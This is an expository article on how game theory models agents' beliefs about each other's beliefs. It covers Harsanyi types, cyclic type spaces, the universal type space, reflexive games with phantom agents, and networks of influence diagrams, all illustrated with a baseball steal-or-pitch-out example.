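# Modelling agents who model each other: nested beliefs, cyclic beliefs and disagreement about a third party

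## What nested beliefs are and why they seem to have no end

A nested belief is a belief about what somebody else believes. A bidder at an auction has beliefs about what a painting is worth, but also about what a rival bidder thinks it is worth, and perhaps about what he thinks she thinks. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several agents do, needs an account of such beliefs because an agent who wants to predict the others has to consider what they expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the study of how players' beliefs about each other affect their choices became a separate research programme in the 1980s.

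An agent's belief hierarchy consists of its beliefs about the facts, its beliefs about the others' beliefs about the facts, and so on. The order of a belief is its level in the hierarchy. A first-order belief is about the facts, a second-order belief is about someone's first-order belief, and a third-order belief is about someone's second-order belief.

The economist John Harsanyi met the problem in games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) gave the example of two firms that compete on price, each unsure of the other's costs and of how much the other knows about its own. What the first firm should charge depends on what it believes the second firm's payoffs are, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's payoffs, and on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first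 firm believes about the second's. Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" and thought it was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

### A baseball game

A simple baseball game from *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) makes the regress easier to see. Alice manages the batting team and has a runner on base. She can tell him to hold or to steal, which means running for the next base while the pitcher is throwing. Bob manages the pitching team and decides at the same moment whether to call a pitch-out, a throw aimed wide of the batter so that the catcher can get the ball to the next base quickly. A pitch-out makes the team more likely to catch the runner if he steals, but it wastes a pitch if he holds.

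Gal and Pfeffer's payoffs also depend on which team is ahead. A simpler version ignores the score and uses rounder numbers. Alice gets 10 for a successful steal and loses 10 if the runner is caught. She gets 0 for holding the runner, or 2 if Bob calls a pitch-out. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. His team catches a fast runner with probability 0.5 after a pitch-out and 0.3 otherwise. For a slow runner, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4.

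Alice's expected payoff from a steal is 10 times the chance that the runner is safe minus 10 times the chance that he is caught. With a fast runner, it is 5 − 5 = 0 against a pitch-out and 7 − 3 = 4 otherwise. With a slow runner, it is 2 − 8 = −6 against a pitch-out and 6 − 4 = 2 otherwise.

| Fast runner | Bob pitches out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | 0 | 4 |
| Alice holds | 2 | 0 |

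| Slow runner | Bob pitches out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | −6 | 2 |
| Alice holds | 2 | 0 |

An agent's conjecture is its probability distribution over the other agents' actions, and a best response is an action that maximises its expected payoff given that conjecture. Suppose Alice expects a pitch-out with probability *q*. If the runner is slow, stealing is worth −6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 8*q* to her and holding is worth 2*q*, so stealing is her best response when *q* is below 0.2. If he is fast, stealing is worth 4(1 − *q*), and the threshold rises to 2/3. Bob wants to keep Alice's payoff low. If he expects a steal with probability *p*, then by the same arithmetic a pitch-out is his best response when *p* is above 0.2 for a slow runner and above 1/3 for a fast one.

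A pure strategy picks one action for certain, and a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here, at either speed. If Alice is sure to steal, Bob should pitch out, but if Bob is sure to pitch out, Alice should hold. If she is sure to hold, he should save the pitch, but if he is sure to save it, she should steal. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. Theorists disagree about what the probabilities mean, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They may describe a player who actually randomises, or the opponent's uncertainty about a choice the player has already made.

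### When the speed is common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a group of diners, two of whom have sauce on their faces. No diner can see her own face. Each messy diner sees the other, so everyone knows that at least one face is messy, but neither messy diner knows that the other knows it. The cook then announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have wiped her face at once if she had been the only messy one, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. Every diner already knew what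 the cook announced, but the announcement gave them knowledge about what the others knew.

Suppose first that the runner is slow, and that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of this, of the rest of the game, and that both managers maximise their expected payoffs. A manager who strictly preferred one action would not randomise, so in equilibrium each must leave the other indifferent. Alice is indifferent when 2 − 8*q* = 2*q*, so Bob pitches out with probability *q* = 0.2. Bob's indifference condition has the same form, and Alice steals with probability 0.2. Her expected payoff is 0.4.

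If it is common knowledge that the runner is fast, Alice is indifferent when 4(1 − *q*) = 2*q*, so Bob pitches out with probability 2/3. Bob is indifferent when 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, so Alice steals with probability 1/3. Her expected payoff rises to 4/3. With a fast runner, Alice steals somewhat more often, while Bob pitches out more than three times as often.

Neither calculation needed explicit nesting, because when the speed is common knowledge, every order of belief repeats the same fact. One payoff table therefore describes both managers and each manager's model of the other.

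### When the speed is in dispute

Now suppose Alice thinks the runner is fast and Bob thinks he is slow. These first-order beliefs are not enough to determine what either should do. Given her belief, Alice should steal if the chance of a pitch-out is below a threshold of 2/3. To estimate that chance, she needs a second-order belief about how fast Bob thinks the runner is, because his own threshold depends on it. But Bob's choice also depends on how likely he thinks a steal is, which depends on how fast he thinks Alice believes the runner to be. So Alice also needs a third-order belief about what Bob believes she believes.

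These beliefs can be uncertain. In one of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, Bob thinks the runner is slow, but thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Alice believes the runner is fast and a 0.2 probability that she believes he is slow. Suppose Bob also assumes that Alice takes her view, whichever it is, to be common knowledge. With the payoffs above, he then expects a steal with probability 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.31. This is above his threshold of 0.2, so he pitches out. His assumption about what Alice takes to be common knowledge is already a belief of the third order and above, and a different assumption can reverse his decision.

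To see how many levels of belief matter, we can keep two of Alice's beliefs fixed and vary the higher ones. She is certain that the runner is fast and that Bob thinks he is slow. Suppose she also thinks Bob is unaware that they disagree and takes the runner's slowness to be common knowledge. She then expects a pitch-out with probability 0.2. Stealing is worth 3.2 to her and holding is worth 0.4, so she steals.

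Suppose instead that she thinks Bob has worked all that out. She thinks he knows that she believes the runner is fast and that she considers him unaware of it, so she expects him to predict a steal and pitch out. If he is certain to pitch out, she gets 0 from stealing and 2 from holding, so she holds. If she thinks Bob has foreseen this too, she expects him to predict a hold and not pitch out, so she should steal. Each further step reverses her choice again.

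| Alice's beliefs about the speed, from the first order up | What she expects from Bob | Her best response |
|---|---|---|
| fast, slow, slow, slow, … | pitch-out with probability 0.2 | steal |
| fast, slow, fast, slow, slow, slow, … | pitch-out | hold |
| fast, slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, slow, slow, … | no pitch-out | steal |
| fast, slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, fast, slow, slow, slow, … | pitch-out | hold |

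The second and third rows agree on the first four orders and differ at the fifth, yet Alice holds in one case and steals in the other. The third and fourth rows agree on the first six. If the table is extended downward, neighbouring rows agree on more and more orders but still lead to opposite actions. So in this game, no matter how many orders of belief are specified, the higher ones can still change what Alice does.

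Each row is an endless list, but it could be solved because every entry from some point on is "slow". This means that somewhere inside Alice's picture of Bob there is a manager who believes the slow speed is common knowledge, and his equilibrium is already known. If the managers disagree openly, so that each knows the other's view, knows that the other knows it, and so on, the entries alternate between fast and slow forever, and there is no innermost manager from whom to start the calculation.

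Nested beliefs can seem endless even when the players' interests don't conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a couple, Liz and Robert, lose each other in a department store with four floors. Both want only to meet. Robert should go to the second floor if he is confident enough that Liz will, but she will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs expectations about her expectations about his, and so on. Here the higher-order expectations support one another instead of reversing the answer. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would be enough for them to meet there, but Robert can't reach common knowledge in any finite number of reasoning steps.

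The beliefs also become harder to write down. With two possible speeds, a first-order belief is a single number, the probability that the runner is fast. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over pairs of a speed and such a number, since Bob may think Alice is more likely to judge the runner fast if he really is. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Bayesian Games* give the general construction. X₀ is the set of possible facts, and Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X. Each later set is Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × Δ(Xₙ₋₁), and a belief of order *n* is a member of Δ(Xₙ₋₁). Even with only two possible facts, the set of first-order beliefs is infinite, and every later set is built from it. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. Harsanyi pointed out that with *n* players, each has to form *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order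 ones, so a player in a game of ten has 9 first-order and 81 second-order expectations.

### Where the different beliefs come from

Game theory usually assumes that Alice and Bob disagree about the runner because they have seen different things. Agents have a common prior when all their beliefs follow from one probability distribution by conditioning on their private information. Suppose both managers start with a probability of 0.5 that the runner is fast, and only Alice has timed him in training. If fast runners record a good time with probability 0.8 and slow ones with probability 0.2, a good time raises her probability to 0.8, while Bob's stays at 0.5. The same prior also determines Bob's second-order belief. If he knows that Alice timed the runner but doesn't know the result, he thinks her probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2.

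The common prior assumption is convenient because one distribution generates every order of belief, but as Gal and Pfeffer note, it implies that agents' beliefs can differ only if they have observed different information. For example, it doesn't allow Bob to think the runner is slow while another agent, who watched the same training session and read the same stopwatch, thinks the runner is fast. Morris (2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why the vast majority of the literature still relies on common priors when economists readily let people differ in their preferences.

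With or without a common prior, a usable model has to resolve the regress. Harsanyi gave each agent a type, a label for everything it believes, including its beliefs about the other agents' types. A finite set of labels that refer to one another can then represent an endless hierarchy. Another approach is to cut the hierarchy off after finitely many steps. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) generalises Harsanyi's types to allow for players who reason only to a finite depth. A third approach is to treat the agents as programs that predict one another and look for a fixed point, a set of predictions that remains correct once every program acts on it.

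## Writing an endless chain of beliefs as a finite model

Harsanyi replaced the endless list of beliefs with types. A player's type covers everything he privately knows, both the details of his payoffs and his beliefs. A player knows his own type but generally not the others', so each type comes with a probability distribution over what he does not know, including the other players' types.

Players may be unsure what results their actions will have, what the others want, or which actions the others can take. Harsanyi reduced all of these to uncertainty about payoffs. For example, he treated an unavailable action as an available one whose payoff is so low that nobody would choose it. In the baseball game, the only uncertain fact is whether the runner is fast or slow.

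In modern notation, K is the set of possible facts, and T_A and T_B are the sets of Alice's and Bob's types. Each of Alice's types has a probability distribution over K × T_B, the set of pairs of a fact and one of Bob's types, and each of Bob's types has a distribution over K × T_A. The sets of types and these distributions make up a type space. With more agents, each distribution is over combinations of a fact and one type for every other agent.

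This definition explains types by other types without being circular, because the modeller first chooses a set of labels with no content of their own and then attaches probabilities to each label. Beliefs of every order follow from those probabilities.

### The smallest loop

Suppose the managers disagree openly: Alice is sure that the runner is fast, Bob is sure that he is slow, and their disagreement is common knowledge. One type for each manager is enough to describe this:

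| Type | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| *a* (Alice) | 1 on (fast, *b*) |
| *b* (Bob) | 1 on (slow, *a*) |

Alice's first-order belief is the speed in the row for *a*. That row also names a type, whose own row gives the speed for her second-order belief, and so on for each higher order.

| Order | Path | Alice's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | The runner is fast. |
| 2 | *a* → *b* | Bob thinks the runner is slow. |
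| 3 | *a* → *b* → *a* | Bob thinks that Alice thinks the runner is fast. |
| 4 | *a* → *b* → *a* → *b* | Bob thinks that Alice thinks that Bob thinks the runner is slow. |

The path returns to *a* after two steps, so the loop generates the whole chain without an innermost manager. A cyclic belief structure is a finite set of models that refer to one another in this way and so represent an endless chain of beliefs.

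Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, count a player as knowing something if he assigns it probability 1. In that sense the managers' disagreement is common knowledge, because each assigns probability 1 to the other's actual type. One of them must be wrong about the runner, but they are both right about each other, whatever the runner's speed.

### A second type for Alice

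Now suppose that Bob is less sure about Alice. As in the earlier example from Gal and Pfeffer, he is certain that the runner is slow, but gives only a 0.8 probability to Alice disagreeing. Alice then needs two types:

| Type | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| *a*₁ (Alice) | 1 on (fast, *b*) |
| *a*₂ (Alice) | 1 on (slow, *b*) |
| *b* (Bob) | 0.8 on (slow, *a*₁), 0.2 on (slow, *a*₂) |

The last row gives Bob's second-order belief. He assigns probability 0.8 to Alice being certain of "fast" and 0.2 to her being certain of "slow". Both of Alice's types assign probability 1 to *b*, so in her third-order belief she is certain that Bob has exactly this second-order belief. If she is of type *a*₂, she agrees with Bob about the runner but is certain that he gives only a 0.2 chance to her agreeing.

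These three types don't fully reproduce the earlier example, because there Bob assumed that Alice took her own view to be common knowledge. Representing that assumption takes five types. Type *a*₁ has to point to a new type of Bob, who is sure that the runner is fast and that Alice is of type *a*₁. Type *a*₂ has to point to another new type of Bob, who is sure that the runner is slow and that Alice is of type *a*₂. Each Alice type forms a closed loop with its new Bob type, in which both managers agree. This is how a type space represents the belief that something is common knowledge. The three-type and five-type models give the original Bob the same first- and second-order beliefs, but different beliefs from the third order on.

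Types can also include beliefs about actions. In Aumann and Brandenburger's version, each type specifies an action, a payoff function and probabilities over the other players' types. In their example, two players, Rowena and Colin, have three types each. In one pair of types, Rowena chooses D, Colin chooses d, and each is certain of the other's choice. But Rowena doesn't know that Colin is certain of her choice, because she gives probability ½ to his being of a type that gives probability ½ to her choosing C. A table with nine cells specifies all of this, along with the players' beliefs of every higher order.

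### Coherence

A type space generates hierarchies whose orders of belief are automatically consistent with one another. A modeller who writes a hierarchy order by order has to ensure this consistency.

One requirement is that agents know their own beliefs. If Alice gives probability 0.8 to "fast", she is certain that she does. Aumann and Brandenburger meet this requirement by having each type assign probabilities only to the other players' types and assuming that each player is certain of his own type.

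Higher orders also have to agree with lower ones. Take the earlier case in which only Alice has timed the runner. The chance that he is fast and records a good time is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other combinations follow in the same way. Together they give Bob's second-order belief, a distribution over pairs of a speed and a probability held by Alice:

| | Alice's probability of "fast" is 0.8 | Alice's probability of "fast" is 0.2 | Total |
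|---|---|---|---|
| Runner is fast | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Runner is slow | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The row totals must equal Bob's first-order belief. If his first-order probability of "fast" were 0.6 instead, the hierarchy would give him two different probabilities for "fast". In general, let μₙ be the belief of order *n*, a distribution over the set Xₙ₋₁ from the construction in the previous section. Coherence requires that summing μₙ₊₁ over everything outside Xₙ₋₁ gives μₙ.

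Bob's hierarchy of beliefs can be coherent and still assign some probability to Alice having beliefs that contradict one another. To rule this out, Bob must also be certain that Alice's hierarchy is coherent, certain that she is certain that his is coherent, and so on. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) calls this stronger condition hereditary coherence.

The conditions a model must place on beliefs depend on the kind of game. In *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) study games with so many players that no individual affects the overall outcome. Their players hold beliefs about how beliefs are distributed in the population, so the model doesn't need the condition that agents know their own beliefs, but the orders of belief must still agree with each other.

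### The space of all hierarchies

A small type space contains only the hierarchies the modeller thought of. If Bob gives probability 0.7 to Alice believing the runner is fast, none of the types above describes him. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which has a type for every coherent hierarchy. *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1993) gave a more elementary construction. For two agents, it goes as follows.

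1. Start from the sets X₀, X₁, X₂, … of the previous section, in which X₀ contains the facts and each later set adds the other agent's beliefs of the next order.
2. Let T⁰ be the set of all endless sequences (μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …) in which μₙ is a belief of order *n*, coherent or not.
3. Keep only the coherent sequences, and call the result T¹. Each of them determines exactly one probability distribution over X₀ × T⁰, that is, over the facts and the other agent's entire sequence.
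4. From T¹, keep the sequences that assign probability 1 to the other agent's sequence being in T¹, and call the result T². From T², keep those that assign probability 1 to the other's being in T², and continue in the same way.
5. The universal type space T consists of the sequences that survive every round.

The third step relies on Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which guarantees that if the probabilities for increasingly long finite stretches of a sequence agree with one another, exactly one probability distribution over the endless sequence fits them all. Oyama (2015) notes in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* that this requires the set of facts to be a complete and separable metric space. Any finite set meets this condition, including the set of two possible speeds.

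The result is T ≅ Δ(X₀ × T), which means that types correspond one-to-one with probability distributions over the facts and the other agent's types. This would fail without the fourth step, because a coherent Bob could give weight to a type of Alice outside the set. As Brandenburger and Dekel put it, common knowledge of coherency "closes the model of beliefs".

A set can match the set of probability distributions over itself, which looks much larger, because the hierarchies never end. Suppose Bob has a probability distribution over the speed and Alice's whole hierarchy. It contains a belief about the speed, one about the speed and her first-order belief, one about the speed and her first two orders of belief, and so on, which together make up Bob's own hierarchy.

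Types can represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, because each such hierarchy is a point in the universal type space T. Every type in any other type space generates a coherent hierarchy and so corresponds to a point in T, as the two types in the open disagreement do. Using types seems to require that the agents have common knowledge of the type space itself. In the universal space this assumption rules out only incoherent beliefs, but in a small type space it also rules out coherent ones. For example, neither manager in the two-type loop can suspect that the other has had second thoughts.

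The universal space is of little use for calculations, though. A strategy for Alice would have to specify an action for every point in the space. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, point out that higher-order beliefs are hard even to elicit, because each order is more complex than the last. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, consider the space so general and cumbersome that it hinders stating and solving specific problems. Modellers therefore work with small type spaces.

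### Finding duplicate types

Two type spaces describe the same beliefs if they generate the same hierarchies, even if they have different numbers of types. Suppose a modeller represents the open disagreement as a loop of four types, *a* → *b* → *a*′ → *b*′ → *a*, in which both of Alice's types are sure of "fast" and both of Bob's are sure of "slow". The beliefs still alternate between "fast" and "slow" forever, so two of the types are redundant.

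In a finite type space, a modeller can find such duplicates by first grouping each agent's types by their first-order beliefs. The modeller then splits any group whose members assign different probabilities to some combination of a fact and a group of the other agent's types, and repeats this until nothing splits. Types that remain together have the same hierarchy. Each round except the last creates at least one new group, so the process always stops.

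Stopping early can merge types that differ in ways that matter. Consider five types, each certain of one speed and one type of the other manager:

| Type | Speed | Other manager's type |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ (Alice) | fast | *b*₁ |
| *b*₁ (Bob) | slow | *a*₂ |
| *a*₂ (Alice) | fast | *b*₂ |
| *b*₂ (Bob) | slow | *a*₃ |
| *a*₃ (Alice) | slow | *b*₂ |

The first sorting puts *a*₁ with *a*₂ and *b*₁ with *b*₂. The next round separates Bob's two types, because *b*₁ points to an Alice who is sure of "fast" and *b*₂ to one who is sure of "slow". Alice's types *a*₁ and *a*₂ then separate too, so all five types are necessary. The hierarchy of *a*₂ is fast, slow, slow, slow, and so on, which is the first row in the earlier table of Alice's best responses. The hierarchy of *a*₁ is the second row. Alice steals if she is *a*₂ and holds if she is *a*₁, so merging the two types would have lost this difference.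 Each further row of the table takes two more types.

Whether merging true duplicates is safe depends on how the modeller solves the game. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not best responses to any conjecture still allowed. Gossner and Veiel cite a 2007 theorem by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game exactly when they have the same hierarchy. The theorem uses a version of rationalizability that lets players believe the others' actions are correlated with the facts. Merging can change equilibrium predictions, however, because agents can attach different actions to two labels with the same hierarchy and so coordinate in ways that the merged model excludes.

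### Phantom agents and awareness graphs

Researchers in Russia arrived at finite graphs of beliefs by a different route. Vladimir Lefebvre introduced the idea of reflexive games in 1965, two years before Harsanyi's paper. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes Lefebvre's models as algebraic and qualitative, with no payoff functions and no equilibrium. Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili turned the idea into a branch of game theory in a 2003 monograph.

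Novikov and colleagues' basic object is the awareness structure, a tree of beliefs in which each belief is a single value. In the baseball game, θ_A is Alice's belief about the speed, θ_AB is her belief about Bob's belief, and θ_ABA is her belief about Bob's belief about her belief. They add an axiom of self-awareness, under which repeating an agent's index twice in a row changes nothing, so θ_AA, what Alice thinks she believes about the speed, equals θ_A.

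Every string of two or more indices stands for a phantom agent, one who exists only in somebody's mind. AB is Bob as Alice imagines him, and ABA is Alice as that imagined Bob imagines her. Phantoms matter because Alice responds to what she expects from AB, whether or not the real Bob resembles him. Each phantom has its own awareness structure, which is the part of the tree below it.

The tree is infinite, but parts of it may be identical. Novikov and colleagues treat agents with identical awareness structures as one agent, and say that a structure has finite complexity if only finitely many different agents remain. The tree can then be drawn as a finite graph. They require finite complexity for their solution concept, informational equilibrium, in which every real and phantom agent chooses a best response to the actions it expects.

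If the managers disagree openly, the graph has only two nodes. The Bob in Alice's mind has the same awareness structure as the real Bob, and the Alice in Bob's mind has the same structure as the real Alice. If Bob instead believes it is common knowledge that the runner is slow, while Alice believes the runner is fast but understands Bob's view perfectly, the graph has three nodes. The real Alice points to the real Bob. He points to a phantom Alice, who thinks the runner is slow and points back to him. Bob is playing against this phantom, who exists only in his mind.

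Cycles of this kind distinguish awareness graphs from hypergames, an older model in which each player sees a different game. Novikov observes that in a hypergame of finite level, every branch ends with a player who believes a particular game is common knowledge. An awareness graph can instead cycle through three agents with three different beliefs and never reach a game that everyone in the branch takes for granted.

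Phantoms also appear in models that don't use the name. Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, study players who bet on the next toss of a possibly biased coin. Everyone sees a public record of earlier tosses, but one player has a longer record and can sell part of it to another. The players outside the sale assume everybody has only the public record. The buyer assumes the seller has only the data she sold, but the seller may have kept some back, so the seller the buyer imagines is a phantom. Each player chooses an equilibrium strategy for the game as she sees it, and the resulting combination of strategies need not be an equilibrium of any single game.

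### Point beliefs and probabilistic types

An awareness structure of finite complexity can be written directly as a type space. Each node of the graph becomes a type that assigns probability 1 to one fact and to one type for every other agent. Novikov credits the link with Bayesian games to Chkhartishvili and concludes that reflexive games with point beliefs remain within the Bayesian framework. These games correspond to finite type spaces in which every agent is certain of everything, though agents may disagree.

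Novikov and Chkhartishvili present their approach as lying between the extremes of Harsanyi's games, in which the distribution of types is common knowledge, and the universal type space. Judging by the translation, their approach seems closer to Harsanyi's than that, because he also extended his theory to players whose beliefs don't follow from a single distribution. The main advantage of point beliefs is simplicity, since a modeller has no probabilities to estimate and can often find explicit solutions.

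A structure of point beliefs can't represent an agent who is uncertain, such as a Bob who gives probability 0.8 to one version of Alice and 0.2 to another. Later work in the same tradition allows uncertainty through multiple awareness structures. In these, each agent considers a set of worlds possible, without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the action whose worst result across those worlds is best.

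| Model | What each agent has | How it represents Bob's doubt about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Point awareness structure | One value at each level | It cannot |
| Multiple awareness structure | A set of possible worlds | Both versions of Alice are possible |
| Type space | A probability distribution | 0.8 for one version, 0.2 for the other |

The set of participants can also differ from world to world, whether or not the model uses probabilities. Novikov gives the example of a bus driver who doesn't know whether there is a child on the road and a child who doesn't know whether a bus is coming. Each considers it possible that nobody else is there. Types can represent this too, if every potential player has an extra type that takes no part in the game. But the list of potential players then has to be common knowledge, and a long list is unwieldy.

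### Keeping only what affects behaviour

Merging duplicates preserves every difference in belief, even those that don't affect what anyone does. Gossner and Veiel fix a particular game and discard those differences too. They describe a type by a sequence of sets of actions, starting with all the agent's actions. The second set contains the actions that are best responses to some conjecture about the other agents' actions, given the type's beliefs about the facts. Each later set contains the actions that are still best responses when the other agents choose only from the actions left to them in the previous round. Types with the same sequence count as one strategic type, and the strategic type space is the smallest representation from which a modeller can compute every round.

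In one of their examples, two players choose between actions *a* and *b*. In a good state, they get 1 each if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In a bad state, *b* is better whatever the other player does. A player loses action *a* in the first round if she thinks the bad state is more likely than the good one. In later rounds, she loses it if she thinks the probability that the state is bad or her opponent has already lost *a* is above one half. Her infinite hierarchy of beliefs matters only through the round in which she loses *a*, if she ever does.

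Gossner and Veiel prove that for every finite game, a finite automaton, which is a graph with finitely many states, generates all the possible sequences. Each path through the graph spells out one strategic type. In the example, two states are enough, one in which both actions remain and one in which only *b* remains. The proof uses the fact that the sets can only shrink. A player with *k* actions can lose actions in at most *k* − 1 rounds. The waits between losses can be arbitrarily long, but they have only finitely many different effects on what can happen next.

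In the baseball game, the method merges all the hierarchies into a single strategic type, because no action is ever eliminated. Whatever Alice believes about the runner's speed, stealing is best if she is sure there will be no pitch-out, and holding is best if she is sure there will be one. Bob can justify either of his actions in the same way. The merged hierarchies include the ones that led Alice to opposite choices in the earlier table. Those choices depended on an assumption that rationalizability doesn't include, namely that the innermost managers play the equilibrium of the game they take to be common knowledge.

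Adding one more possible fact makes higher-order beliefs matter again. Suppose the runner may be injured and so certain to be caught, in which case Alice loses 10 by stealing, whatever Bob does. If Alice is sure that the runner is injured, she holds. If Bob is sure that she believes this, he doesn't pitch out. If Alice is instead sure that the runner is merely slow and that Bob is reasoning in this way, she steals. If Bob is sure that Alice has these beliefs, he pitches out, and if Alice foresees this, she holds. The pattern repeats every four steps, so a finite automaton can represent chains of any length. Gossner and Veiel's second example has a similar cycle, with a period of two.

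A strategic type space is valid only for the game it was built for, because changing payoffs can change which beliefs matter. The theorem also covers only finite games and the version of rationalizability that allows correlated beliefs. Gossner and Veiel leave open whether finite descriptions are enough for versions that restrict correlation. Bayesian Nash equilibrium has no comparable round-by-round procedure, and its outcomes can depend on correlations that the sequences of action sets don't record.

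## Drawing the agents' models as a network

A table of types records what agents believe, but not what they observe before acting, which events they take into account, or whether they reason at all. In the 2008 paper that the baseball game comes from, Gal and Pfeffer draw these details as a network of influence diagrams, with one diagram for each mental model and arrows between diagrams to show who attributes which model to whom.

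### Blocks and Mod nodes

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with chance nodes for uncertain events, decision nodes for choices and payoff nodes for the results. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, each decision and payoff node belongs to one agent. An arrow into a chance or payoff node means its value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the value of the starting node before choosing.

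The baseball game needs six nodes: the runner's speed, Alice's decision to steal or hold, Bob's decision about the pitch-out, whether Bob's team catches the runner, and a payoff for each manager. Arrows run from the speed and the two decisions to the catch, and from the catch and the two decisions to the payoffs. No arrow leads into either decision, because the managers choose at the same time and neither observes the speed.

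Every node of the network is a whole MAID, which Gal and Pfeffer call a block. If Alice thinks the runner is fast and Bob thinks he is slow, the modeller draws the MAID's six nodes twice, once in a *Fast* block where the speed is "fast" with probability 1 and once in a *Slow* block where it is "slow" with probability 1.

The modeller then specifies who reasons in which block by giving every block a Mod node for each combination of an agent and a decision. Mod[Bob, Steal] in the *Slow* block gives Bob's probabilities for the block that Alice uses when she decides whether to steal. A Mod node is an ordinary chance node whose values are blocks, so it can depend on other nodes. For example, in Gal and Pfeffer's model of a vote where two of the voters may be colluding, two Mod nodes depend on the same event.

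An agent may also follow a fixed rule instead of reasoning. Suppose the managers have common knowledge that the runner is slow, and experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Each manager may be tempted to follow the advice, because the experts can then be blamed if it goes wrong. In Gal and Pfeffer's example, each manager believes that the other will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and choose a best response with probability 0.3. The network has three blocks, and the main one contains the whole game. In the second block, a chance node that always has the value "steal" replaces Alice's decision, which makes her an automaton. The third block does the same for Bob and the pitch-out. In the main block, Mod[Bob, Steal] gives probability 0.7 to the second block and 0.3 to the main block, and Mod[Alice, PitchOut] gives 0.7 to the third block and 0.3 to the main block.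 Each manager's Mod node for his or her own decision gives probability 1 to the main block.

With the payoffs from the running example, Bob expects a steal with probability at least 0.7, which is above his threshold of 0.2, so he pitches out. Alice expects a pitch-out with probability at least 0.7, so she holds. Bob is therefore wrong about Alice, which the network allows.

Whenever a Mod node gives positive probability to another block, the modeller draws an arrow to that block and labels the arrow with the agent and the decision. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), Halpern and Rêgo read such an arrow as a second-order belief. An arrow from *Slow* to *Fast* labelled (Bob, Steal) means that, in *Slow*, Bob believes that Alice believes *Fast* is the true game when she makes her decision. This reading doesn't suit arrows that lead to automata, which need not believe anything.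 Halpern and Rêgo's models cover agents who may be unaware of some available actions. They think networks of influence diagrams could cover such agents too, with some extra consistency requirements.

Two arrows represent the managers' open disagreement. Mod[Bob, Steal] in *Slow* gives probability 1 to *Fast*, and Mod[Alice, PitchOut] in *Fast* gives probability 1 to *Slow*. Every other Mod node points to its own block. This is the two-type loop from the previous section, with blocks in place of types. If Bob were unsure what Alice thinks of the runner, his Mod node would split its probability between the two blocks.

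### Converting the network into one diagram

To solve a network, Gal and Pfeffer convert it into a single MAID and find a Nash equilibrium of that. The conversion has six steps:

1. Copy each block into its own fragment of the new diagram. Make a separate copy for each agent of any chance or payoff node that a decision can affect, because the agents may expect different actions. Other nodes, such as the speed, need only one copy per block.
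2. Within each agent's set of copies, keep the arrows and probabilities of the original block.
3. For each decision, add a decision node in which its owner chooses a best response. Draw arrows into it from whatever the owner observes first.
4. For each agent and decision, add a chance node for the action that the agent expects. The owner's node depends on the best response, and the other agents' nodes depend on the owner's node. Each also depends on the agent's Mod node for that decision.
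5. Wherever a Mod node gives positive probability to another block, draw an arrow from the owner's expected action in that block to the modelling agent's expected action in this one.
6. Make each expected-action node work as a switch, so that it copies the action from whichever block the Mod node selects.

For the open disagreement, step 5 adds two arrows between the fragments, one from Alice's action in *Fast* to the action Bob expects of her in *Slow*, and one from Bob's action in *Slow* to the action Alice expects of him in *Fast*. Each block has ten nodes, including the Mod nodes, and the combined diagram has 34.

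An influence diagram cannot contain a cycle, because no node can depend on its own value. The managers' loop doesn't create a cycle. Alice's forecast of Bob affects the payoff she expects, but no arrow leads from the forecast into her decision, since she doesn't observe what he does. The two strategies still depend on each other, and the equilibrium accounts for this.

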